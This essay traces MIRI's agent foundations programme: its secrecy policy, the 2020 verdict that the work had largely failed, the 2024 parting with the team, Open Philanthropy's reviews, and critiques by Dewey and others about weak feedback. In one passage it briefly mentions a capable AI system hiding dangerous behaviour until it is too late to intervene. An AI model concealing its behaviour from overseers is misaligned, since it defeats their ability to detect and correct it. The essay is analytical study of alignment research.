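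Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI under this policy, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, published in August 2024, he wrote that his impression, "contrary to some views at MIRI", was that the lack of feedback loops slows secret research significantly. He felt somewhat burned out on highly secretive work after the experience. He also found it hard to see how such work would do any good. There was always an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He still thought that some work, roughly work on dangerous AI capabilities, should stay private.

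The disagreement depends largely on how much outsiders can contribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a definition has a flaw, and that each person who understands the work has a 5% chance of spotting it in a given year. Five colleagues working in private have a 23% chance of finding it, while fifty readers have a 92% chance. But if forty-five of those readers are outsiders who misunderstand the work, and each has only a 0.1% chance, adding them to the five colleagues raises the total from 23% to just 26%, which may not justify the time spent writing for them. Soares had reason to think most outsiders were like this, since he kept meeting readers who had missed the point.

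Neither Soares nor Demski measured the policy's effect, and MIRI had no public version of the same programme for comparison. Demski's judgement is only one researcher's impression, but it probably deserves more weight than Soares's because Demski had worked under the policy for years, whereas Soares was predicting what it would do.

One of Soares's own results illustrates a possible drawback of secrecy and of giving writing a low priority. He mentioned in the 2018 update that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while working on something else. In a footnote he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", because he was not putting much time into papers. Logicians outside MIRI could not check the result until somebody wrote it up, although they had already shown they could contribute to work on tiling.

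### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In December 2019, MIRI was expanding and raising $1 million (MIRI 2019). It had added eight research staff in two years, with a ninth due to start in February, and hoped to add about ten more by the end of 2021. In the same post, Soares wrote that progress on the new research directions had been slower than expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress" because he felt less confused each week. For example, the researchers might notice that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and hierarchies, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed at how much time such groundwork had taken, but expected exciting results on core alignment problems "reasonably soon".

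A year later, Soares wrote in an update that the project had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020), meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the work to keep their main efforts on it. Part of the reason was that it was moving too slowly, given how hard they thought alignment was and how soon they thought there might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. He argued that because alignment researchers work under a deadline, they should drop a project that is too slow and look for one with a real chance. Soares and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the underlying theory, and some of the staff kept trying to rescue the projects.

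The two reports are consistent, because a researcher can become less confused every week and still be too slow to meet a deadline. The first report also appeared in an appeal for donations, which gave MIRI an incentive to be optimistic, though Soares was open about the delays. His main sign of progress in 2019 was a feeling of growing clarity, which is a poor guide to whether a project will work, since working on the wrong framework can produce much the same feeling. Finding that one tool fits several problems is better evidence, but it shows how neat the framework is, not whether anyone can build an aligned system with it.

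MIRI got a more useful signal from predicting results. Soares had said publicly roughly what he expected and when, and by the end of 2020 he and Yudkowsky had lost hope. This was a working feedback loop of a kind, but it took nearly four years from the start of the programme. MIRI also tried forecasting its agent foundations research. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares in predicting how much progress MIRI would make in each research area that year. Such a forecast makes a disappointing year harder to overlook, but someone still has to judge how much progress there was.

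MIRI credited part of its change of course to better feedback. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many of its researchers moved to the countryside, where they lived and worked in small groups. MIRI wrote that research there seemed to have "shorter feedback cycles" and more experiments on the points that mattered most, which led to more changes of direction. The largest of these was the move away from the 2017 programme. If that is right, feedback had been slow partly because of how the researchers' work was organised, and they could have reached the same conclusion earlier by working differently.

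MIRI learned from this signal in 2020 that it should stop, but not what had gone wrong. Soares was unsure whether the fault lay in how MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject, or the theory behind it. If MIRI had carried out a good plan badly, it should try again with better management or different people. If the subject was simply hard, the plan might succeed with more time than MIRI thought it had. If the theory was wrong, more time and better management would be wasted. MIRI described itself as regrouping and searching for new plans.

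### What the 2020 verdict meant for agent foundations

The 2020 announcement did not end MIRI's work on agent foundations, though it is easy to read that way. A participant in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, wrote that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to the subject. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute was scaling back the new research directions and was still pursuing agent foundations and embedded agency. The participant explained that he had used "agent foundations" broadly, for any attempt to understand agency from the ground up. The 2017 programme also fits that definition, and Soares had called the two lines of research "quite contiguous".

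The 2020 verdict on the newer programme lowers confidence in MIRI's ability to judge its own progress more than it lowers confidence in agent foundations. The newer programme's failure does give some reason to doubt agent foundations, because the two shared leaders and a way of thinking, and Soares believed that the newer one offered better guideposts. If MIRI could not steer that programme with clearer signals, it might have been steering agent foundations no better. But the newer programme had the harder task. It aimed at a practical new way of building AI, and it could fail through bad engineering even if the theory was sound. Agent foundations aimed at understanding, and it had produced theorems, such as those about logical induction, that remained true whatever happened to the software.

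MIRI assessed its public research that year favourably and singled out two new frameworks as its most interesting published work. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of learning for cases where the truth may not be among the learner's hypotheses. Both address gaps in AIXI that had motivated the programme from the beginning.

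Some researchers also changed direction because of what they had learned. According to MIRI, Demski moved around December 2018 from classical decision theory, which treats learning and deciding as separate problems, to an approach based on learning theory. This is at least evidence that people in the programme could abandon an idea they had worked on, but it's harder to know whether the new direction was better.

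### Too little time and more hope in policy

MIRI kept the agent foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 but put no effort into expanding it. During these years it also looked for new plans, wrote up its views and talked with other researchers. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it had changed its strategy during the previous year. It now aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and for public communication in support of that. It would also continue a portfolio of research, probably at a lower priority.

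MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said MIRI made the change because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope that governments might act. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers expected AGI in a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6. The mean was higher partly because one researcher expected it to take 52 years. Policymakers and the public had also responded better than MIRI expected to warnings about extinction. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* had been the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Bourgon had attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking participants how likely AI was to lead to doomsday. Policy efforts still seemed "very unlikely to save us", but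 every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated both reasons. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI has kept to the new strategy. *Announcing* (Friedman and Bensinger, 2026) urged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt.

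The argument from time depends on how long remains before dangerous AI arrives and how much longer the research would need. MIRI's poll gave a figure for the time remaining, but none of these announcements gave one for the research. If only nine years remain, a programme that needs thirty more should stop, unless somebody can delay dangerous AI, but a programme that needs eight should speed up. Weak feedback makes it very hard to estimate how long the research would take. MIRI's pessimism may well have been right, since ten years of agent foundations had left its central problems unsolved, but nobody could easily check it.

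One reader made a related complaint in reply to the January announcement on LessWrong. He had argued since 2011 that MIRI was overconfident in its ability to solve alignment quickly, and now thought it was probably overconfident about how hard alignment was. He put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about 50%, which he considered more than enough to justify a pause, so he largely agreed with MIRI's policy while disagreeing with its certainty about the research.

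In a footnote to the announcement, MIRI reported a different objection to alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On this view, today's researchers would probably fail even with another fifty years, and a pause is useful mainly because it allows time to produce better ones. MIRI did not present this as the view of the whole institute, and noted that its staff had different levels of hope about technical research.

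MIRI also published a dissent by a staff member, Lisa Thiergart. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to communications and policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, hire more empirical researchers and direct more of the work towards regulation. For example, it could help regulators find sound measurements to base safety standards on, and use its experience in agent foundations to supply the theory. She expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation in the following one to three years. Theory tied to a safety standard would also get feedback sooner, because regulators and companies would have to try using it, though this would test whether the theory was useful for regulation, not whether it solved MIRI's original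 problems.

### Parting with the team

In June 2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI advanced, they had grown more pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and had moved on to other priorities. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and called its research a true attempt to solve one of humanity's most important problems.

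MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. As sponsor, MIRI would have received and administered donations reserved for the group, as it already did for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Sponsorship would have required some administrative work but little of MIRI's own money, so the deadline does not fully explain why MIRI turned it down. In the newsletter, MIRI said only that parting ways "made the most sense".

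A LessWrong reader was puzzled by this decision and asked why MIRI, if it now wanted a pause, would not sponsor research on the problems people would need to solve during it. He argued that even if the plan was to raise a generation of genetically enhanced geniuses, it would be better to give them as much earlier work as possible. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it themselves. The employee still thought it was good that the research existed. The employee added that MIRI was open to projects that would be valuable with or without a pause, if they suited MIRI or were unlikely to happen elsewhere, but did not name any alignment research that met this standard.

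A little algebra makes the disagreement clearer. Let *p* be the probability of a long pause, *a* the value of agent foundations research if there is no pause, and *b* its value if there is one. The expected value of the research is

(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*

The argument from time implies that *a* is small, because the research will not finish before dangerous AI arrives. It does not affect *b*. To conclude that the sum is small, MIRI's leaders must also have thought that *p* was small, that *b* was small, or both. They did think a pause unlikely. Soares and Yudkowsky also had a reason to think *b* was small, since they would have left the problem to people with enhanced minds. This reconstruction would explain the "aggregate" hope in the reply, but MIRI did not set out its reasoning this way. "Aggregate" may instead have meant that too few of the leaders were hopeful.

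A low value of *p* is an awkward reason for an institute that campaigns for a pause, because its campaign is also worth little unless a pause happens and people use the time well. Another reader described the value of a delay as its length multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights about alignment, and pointed out that a year's delay achieves little if no useful research takes place in that year. MIRI could answer that other people could do the research while its own staff were better employed trying to bring about the pause. That division of labour is sensible and fits the employee's remark that the existence of agent foundations was good for the world. The parting would then be a decision about where the work should take place, as well as a judgement of how promising it was.

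*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* gives some support to this interpretation. Demski wrote that MIRI had eliminated his team as part of its change of strategy, and that the process of deciding this had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. But several people, some of them at MIRI, had told him to continue roughly the same work. They would be unlikely to have said so if MIRI had generally concluded that the research was worthless or misdirected.

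### Reasons MIRI did not give

MIRI said it ended its support because progress was slow against a deadline, it had more hope for policy, and its leaders had little hope for agent foundations in particular. It did not say in these announcements that the team could not tell whether it was making progress. Outside critics made that diagnosis. Soares's uncertainty about why the 2017 programme had failed is consistent with it, but he was describing other research. Demski complained of missing feedback loops, but he blamed secrecy for slowing the work and did not say this was why MIRI closed the team.

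MIRI also did not say it was short of money. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, and it spent less that year than planned. It did not know whether the donors who had supported its alignment research would fund communications and policy, so it had some reason to be careful, but nothing suggests that it had to drop the team to save money. A reader of the June newsletter thought the split would let MIRI take more controversial positions without harming the researchers, who could raise money from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics. This may have been a benefit, but MIRI did not mention it.

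Some of MIRI's staff still regard the programme as a success. In a discussion of MIRI's (2025) fundraising appeal, a potential donor asked which past projects had been "home runs" and how MIRI could tell. An employee, speaking personally, replied that the agent foundations team seemed like "a slam dunk at the time", because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee was judging agent foundations by its influence on a discussion, but MIRI had started the research to make powerful AI safe.

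A commenter on the June 2024 newsletter said it would be interesting to read a postmortem of the agent foundations work. MIRI's announcements that year do not include one. They explain why MIRI expected the research to achieve too little in the time available, but not which results had brought alignment closer or when the researchers could have known this.

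## The critics' case that progress could not be told from drift

Agent foundations research came closest to an independent audit in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. The grantmaker asked how relevant the research was to the risks of advanced AI and how much progress MIRI had made. Both questions were hard to answer because few people had the background to judge MIRI's papers. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia on problems that belonged to no established subfield.

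### The 2016 review

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all on highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer researchers, because it wanted to know what MIRI would gain by hiring more people. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano might have helped write, since he was one of its four technical advisors, along with Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisors reviewed each of the first four results in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student.

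| Result | Outside reviewers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A safe form of self-reference in a proof assistant | One | Technically impressive; few computer scientists could have done it |
| Optimal predictors, an unfinished draft on approximating hard computations | Two | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence, on probabilities that respect logical relations between statements | Two | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
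| Learning to predict when the answers may take arbitrarily long to arrive | Two | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Logical induction, not yet written up | None; Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation | Too early to judge |

Daniel Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. He and two of his colleagues then met with the advisors for a day to compare impressions.

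The advisors generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety. Some thought that solutions would help but be hard to reach. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. According to one summary of their discussion, the reviewed work amounted to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

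Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that its agenda had little potential compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000. Most of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, it brought new people into the field, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

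One reason was that the reviewers might be wrong about the research. Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics for longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and suggested that he might understand the alignment problem better than the others. But he had also started out pursuing MIRI's approach, so he may have shared more of its assumptions. The review could not distinguish between these explanations. Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two years, and said that a renewal would probably require a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case for the research, impressive work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

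### What an unimpressed reviewer proves

MIRI had predicted the verdict, telling Open Philanthropy in advance that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Soares estimated an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call the paper on delayed answers "good", and a 20% chance for the one on inductive coherence.

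If Soares was right, the poor verdicts were weak evidence that MIRI's work had drifted. He believed that MIRI was making progress, so his figures can be used as the chance that reviewers praise work that is making progress. Such work would get a poor verdict 92% of the time for the first paper and 80% for the second. Even if reviewers never praise work that has drifted, two independent poor verdicts multiply the odds that MIRI was making progress by only 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74. Someone who started out 50% confident that MIRI was making progress should end up about 42% confident. Praise would have been much stronger evidence because it was much less expected.

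MIRI deserves credit for making this forecast before it saw the reviews, since the same explanation afterwards would have looked like an excuse. But researchers who had drifted without noticing could have made the same correct forecast.

The forecast also implies that outsiders cannot judge MIRI by the usual means. A donor would learn little from asking a few professors to review a few papers. She would have to spend weeks talking to the researchers, wait years for unmistakable results, or trust MIRI because of its record. The people who do spend weeks talking to the researchers mostly find the work promising already, so their opinions are not a fair sample.

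MIRI's forecast about hurried reviewers doesn't explain why Dewey remained unconvinced. He had worked with MIRI before, knew alignment research well, and had talked with its staff far more than the academics had. Soares admitted that the size of the gap had surprised him, and blamed his own explanations. When Dewey asked which specific failures would follow if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty, Soares tried to answer directly. Soares thought he should have said at once that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote down his understanding so far, and Soares discovered how many of his ideas had come across as something quite different.

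A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this explanation made matters worse. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing than the one MIRI had received. If MIRI could not convince someone like Dewey, he wrote, it started to look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group", and he thought mediocre research was a much more likely explanation than poor communication. Soares's account is plausible, because new fields do lack textbooks and shared vocabulary. But the review would have been much the same whether MIRI had explained good research badly or sincerely believed in poor research.

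### The choice of papers and the measure of progress

The choice of papers probably also counted against MIRI. Soares said he had sent the 2015 results that MIRI considered most important, and had not expected Open Philanthropy to use them to judge technical skill. He had warned that some of them would not impress reviewers. Open Philanthropy's staff thought he meant that the outside reviews would be weak evidence, but he meant that the papers themselves were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability. He was therefore surprised when the decision relied heavily on the advisors' reviews of them. MIRI had also submitted a paper written for academic readers, on how agents can reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. A respected AI conference accepted it, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the review's other criteria.

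Soares agreed that two of the papers were technically easy, and said the proof in one had taken less than a week. He thought the hard part came earlier, when Scott Garrabrant noticed that a reasoner about mathematics should be able both to respect the logical relations between statements and to learn from patterns in which statements turn out to be true. Garrabrant then noticed that the most obvious method of achieving either one rules out the other. The two papers worked out the two methods separately, and MIRI said that recognizing the conflict between them led to logical induction.

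If this history is right, two papers that reviewers found unimpressive were steps towards MIRI's best result, which Garrabrant and his colleagues produced within months. This is good evidence that the reviewers' scores were a poor measure of how promising the work was. It's weaker evidence that anyone could have known how promising it was at the time, since Soares explained why the steps mattered after he had seen where they led.

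A donor who gave to MIRI for the first time that winter made a similar complaint. He called the assessment of progress "quite unfair" and the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics and thought MIRI's output might match that of some of the most talented, a much higher standard than the wording suggested. He also thought the remark about supervision was confused, because it is much easier to make quick progress in an established field than to lay the foundations of a new one. Stating a problem precisely can be the main achievement, even if the solution is then easy.

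Steinhardt answered that the reviewers had judged the foundations and not just the difficulty of the proofs. He quoted an outside review of the paper on inductive coherence, whose definition places a requirement on sequences of statements in which each implies the next. The reviewer asked why anyone should care about those sequences, and could not see why these were the right properties to require. The reviewer added that the paper ignored limits on computation, even though they were the reason for studying the subject. The donor conceded that he had underrated this part of the review. He thought it was still unclear whether MIRI was building useful theory and explaining it badly, or not building anything useful. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, but the advisors did not.

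He had one piece of evidence for his choice. For years he had thought decision theory was irrelevant to AI safety, and people at MIRI had repeatedly failed to persuade him otherwise. More than a year later they succeeded. So he judged that, in at least one case, MIRI had been right about something important before it could explain why. One case is only modest evidence, since a group that often talks to sympathetic people will persuade some of them of false things.

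Steinhardt's example shows that agent foundations had one feedback loop that worked within months. A computer scientist with no stake in the programme read a definition and asked whether it captured the right thing, which a proof cannot settle. Logical induction later gave a better answer. But the reviewers had only their general judgement on whether any such definition would help someone align a machine.

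### The 2017 renewal

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI sooner than it had expected, granting $3.75 million over three years. It gave $1.25 million a year, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. The researcher had a reputation in the field as outstanding, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors agreed. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Second, it had made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

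Given Soares's forecast, praise from such a person was surprising enough that it should change people's minds. How much it should change them depends on how many experts had read the work. One enthusiast among two leading researchers is impressive, but one among fifty is to be expected. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many people it had approached. It also said that it would not generally make such a grant on the basis of one review, and that on balance its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical of the research. The case had become stronger for a more modest claim, that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

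The public could not examine the new evidence. A reader who asked about it was told only that the decision had rested largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and that Open Philanthropy did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. She objected that a panel should have judged the work and that the logical induction paper had still not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. By contrast, the original review had been unusually open, with most of the reports on the finished papers published in full.

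The critic who had compared MIRI to a mystical tradition lost $1,000 on the renewal. He had bet at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favourable than the first. After paying, he said that MIRI was evidently doing better than he had supposed. The bet was easy to settle because it was about a funder's opinion. A bet on whether the research was getting closer to its goal would have been much harder to define.

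### Dewey's argument and Soares's answers

Dewey set out his own doubts in the 2017 post *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and standard decision theory do not satisfactorily describe how an AI system should reason. He also agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced system if they have no description of it that gives them confidence. But he doubted that highly reliable agent design would provide such a description.

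He considered a future in which HRAD had reached a high level of maturity and researchers had done little other work on alignment. He put the probability that HRAD would then significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20%, or about 10% once he took other alignment research into account. Both figures estimate how useful a completed theory would be, not whether MIRI was making progress towards one. Slow progress or drift would reduce the value of the research further.

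Dewey's first argument was that HRAD lacked a precedent. As he understood it, the aim was a set of axioms that completely describes some aspect of reasoning. He could find no case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI, which is close to what HRAD was trying to produce, didn't seem to have been applicable to real systems. He also thought that a practical system could only approximate the axioms, and that the approximation might lose the properties that made them attractive. The theory's concepts might also be the wrong ones. A neural network that predicts its next input could in principle be described as an approximation to an ideal predictor, but the description might not help anyone understand how the network fails.

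Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas AI researchers already used, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and a search through possible futures, and so added little for them. He thought the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes offered better precedents. Bayesian reasoning helps machine learning researchers see why a method works and which tools suit a problem, and he expected a good model of logical uncertainty to help in the same way.

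This is a reasonable defence of theory, but it changes what HRAD is supposed to deliver. Dewey had mentioned that two very accomplished machine learning researchers found AIXI a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this "a much weaker case for HRAD" than the one he understood MIRI to be making. MIRI had argued that advanced AI would probably be catastrophic without significant progress on many of these problems. Ideas that sometimes help a designer choose a method are valuable, but lacking them would not obviously be catastrophic.

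Dewey's second argument was that HRAD had few advocates among AI researchers, including those who took the risks of AI seriously. MIRI's isolation from academia and unusual writing style could explain some of this, but he gave two reasons to doubt that they explained most of it. First, the reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and some had praised one of the papers, which would be less likely if they were dismissing MIRI for social reasons. Second, MIRI's other topics had attracted more interest. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley, were working on how to specify values and how to build systems that accept correction. MIRI had proposed those topics too, with the same reputation and much the same style, so neither can easily explain why HRAD attracted less.

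The comparison is the best evidence in this part of the essay, but it doesn't completely separate merit from fashion, because the more popular topics were also closer to ordinary machine learning. Dewey himself was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, even though it had won few advocates among philosophers in general. He relied on the judgment of the few philosophers he knew to have seriously evaluated it, and he blamed communication for the lack of wider support. He did not make the same allowance for HRAD because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had examined it closely and been convinced.

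Soares had answered this argument when he defended MIRI against the 2016 review. He said that MIRI deliberately chose topics it did not expect academia or industry to like, often because they looked unimportant or impossible by ordinary standards. Its researchers had also thought about these topics for so long that their reasons were hard to convey quickly. If he was right, HRAD's unpopularity is weak evidence against it, but MIRI had also given up one of the few outside signals it had.

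In the discussion beneath Dewey's essay, Wei Dai, a digital currency pioneer who had also worked on decision theory, suggested that the four advisors might share a blind spot, because all of them had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches to alignment based on it. Dai added that Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted anyone similarly likely to be critical when it assessed a grant to OpenAI, where two of the four worked. Another participant replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had begun with MIRI's approach and moved away from it. Dai then named several outsiders active in agent foundations, who would also have had biases, but different ones.

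Dewey's third argument was that another approach looked better. He thought researchers could train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. To do something terrible, such a system would have to get there through steps that people endorsed. Even a rough model of human judgement would show that people don't want it to kill them. The system could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting.

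Dewey expected that if designers' lack of theory did leave advanced AI open to unknown problems, some of those problems would show up as failures in earlier, weaker systems. Researchers who were looking for them could then work out what theory they needed. He accepted that this might fail, because some dangerous behaviour could appear only in a system capable enough to hide it until it was too late to intervene. Soares thought waiting was risky. He expected methods for directing a system's reasoning at the right problem to be particularly hard to "hack together from scratch late in development", so designers who had not prepared the theory would have to make important decisions by guesswork.

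Dewey and Soares therefore disagreed partly about which signals would arrive in time. Dewey expected useful warnings from real systems while people could still act on them, but Soares thought the theory would take longer to develop than the time left after those warnings. Neither had direct evidence, since the systems in question didn't exist.

Dewey still wanted some of the work to continue. Other funders were likely to neglect it, and he wanted enough of it done for people to learn whether they had underrated it. He thought MIRI was about the right size for that. One reader of the essay thought this was too cautious and argued that if a line of research had a 10% chance of being decisive for humanity's survival, as many people as possible should work on it. This would follow if those people had nothing better to do, but Dewey thought they did.

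### Vague proposals and concrete ones

Dewey's preferred alternative drew heavily on Christiano's writing, but Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. People at MIRI had looked at Christiano's ideas without writing down their objections, and Christiano was almost the only person who could answer questions about them.

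Christiano agreed with the basic point but thought the greater concreteness of his own approach worked in the opposite direction. He was writing pseudocode and code, which other people could examine line by line, while MIRI's proposals were often too vague to attack that way. His example was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Christiano had given concrete definitions of a similar process, and critics had argued over whether these captured human values. He thought Yudkowsky's version had escaped such criticism because it was too vague, and because it had so many other problems that this was not the first concern.

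He also expected MIRI to face many of the same problems later. Machine learning systems can behave unreliably in unfamiliar situations, and he argued that logical inductors have analogous problems. Anyone who wanted to build an agent from MIRI's theory would have to solve them, probably by methods that would also work for machine learning. He took this as a reason to work on the difficulties both approaches share before those specific to MIRI's, such as decision theory and self-reference.

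Dai accepted only part of this. MIRI had been criticised too, he replied, since people including Dai had faulted Yudkowsky's proposal for being vague. He also doubted that the two approaches shared as many problems as Christiano claimed. MIRI wanted to design an agent that could safely improve itself, while Christiano wanted to organise many copies of a short-lived human reasoner into something more capable. But Dai thought the point about concreteness was fair, admitted that he was unsure how to weigh it against the lack of scrutiny, and suggested a workshop on Christiano's ideas.

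Both men had identified a reason why the number of known objections is a bad measure of a proposal's quality. Critics find few faults in an idea if they have spent little time on it or if it is too vague to be clearly wrong. Vagueness is the worse problem for research with weak feedback, because more discussion does not necessarily cure it. A workshop on Christiano's code could turn up a specific mistake in a day, while one on a vague goal may produce only a general sense of dissatisfaction. Christiano's criticism applies to the plan for getting from results such as logical induction to an aligned machine, which is where critics most needed something definite to examine. It doesn't apply to the results themselves, because MIRI's finished mathematics was extremely precise.

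Dai also noticed that during 2016 Christiano seemed to have raised his estimate of how hard parts of his own approach were, and took this as a reason for Dewey to be less optimistic about it. The change is also a sign that the approach was getting feedback, since Christiano had revised his view of particular parts within a year.

### The feedback argument stated openly

A commenter on Dewey's essay made weak feedback his main complaint about HRAD, writing that "it has no empirical feedback mechanisms". He added that he would pay more attention when a theoretical paper on AI safety proposed an experiment that could disprove it. Neither the 2016 review nor Dewey's essay had made weak feedback its main complaint.

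Dewey thought that HRAD could get more empirical feedback, even though it was hard to get on some problems. Many AI systems already operate under something like logical uncertainty. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has the rules and the position but must estimate which move is best. If HRAD could explain when such programs fail, that would be evidence that the theory was useful. Dewey wrote that attempts of this kind were the most likely way for him to become more confident in HRAD. His suggestion weakens the claim that agent foundations could not be tested before advanced AI arrived. A failed test would not have been decisive, since MIRI was interested in much more capable systems, but a success would have answered his complaint that there was no precedent.

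In November 2020 a LessWrong user asked for substantial critiques of the agent foundations agenda. The replies suggest that few existed. A MIRI employee pointed to arguments, such as Christiano's, that other methods could achieve good outcomes more easily. Another respondent regretted that most of the criticism he had collected was aimed at short timelines, sudden leaps in AI ability or concern for the distant future, rather than at the work of Garrabrant, Demski or Kosoy. He also quoted a 2019 essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who saw alignment as an attempt to solve large parts of philosophy for every possible kind of creature. Nostalgebraist imagined an "Alignment monastery" that would carry on the work for centuries. He would be glad that it existed, but wasn't sure he would ever expect it to succeed, least of all by a set date. Weak feedback would matter less in such a place, because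 nobody would be relying on it to finish the work before dangerous AI arrived.

The most forceful version of the feedback argument came in 2025, in a reply to an essay by Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher. Altair had written that he found it hard to imagine how experiments would be relevant to his work, because he wanted to understand powerful agents, which do not exist yet. The critic answered that for every simple mathematical model that describes a complicated system well, there are a million similar-looking models that do not, and only evidence can tell them apart. The critic also argued that people overestimate how reliably elegance points to useful mathematics, because they remember the abstract work that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did.

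The critic also argued that researchers already had something to observe. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and researchers can run cheap experiments on current AI models, which are agents to some extent. He questioned why anyone should trust a theory of agency's partial results about future machines if the theory doesn't apply to either. He thought researchers also needed data on the more basic question of how closely any real system resembles the agents in the theory. Without experiments, he argued, a researcher could keep proving correct theorems with "precisely zero means" of discovering that the theory was unsuitable.

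"Zero" feedback is too strong a claim, because counterexamples and impossibility theorems can reveal errors. The critic's argument applies better to the choice of subject. A counterexample can show that a definition of an ideal agent is wrong, but showing that ideal agents are the wrong thing to study requires comparing the theory with a real system.

Altair replied that by "experiments" he did not mean all contact with reality. He constantly worried about whether his assumptions were realistic, and he intended to apply his theory once it made strong claims. "But I don't even have one yet," he wrote, so there was not really anything to check. He had been working for a little over three years and would not be surprised to need a few more. The answer is candid, and having nothing to check may be a normal stage in developing a theory. But drift is hardest to detect at this stage, because a researcher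 who is three years from a good theory and one who will never have one could both truthfully give the same report.

Another participant compared agent foundations to string theory, whose critics complain that its subject matter can't be tested by experiment. Altair objected that he was trying to produce testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The other participant said he would like to see them, and that the lasting failure to connect idealised models with real systems had made him doubt that the models were relevant.

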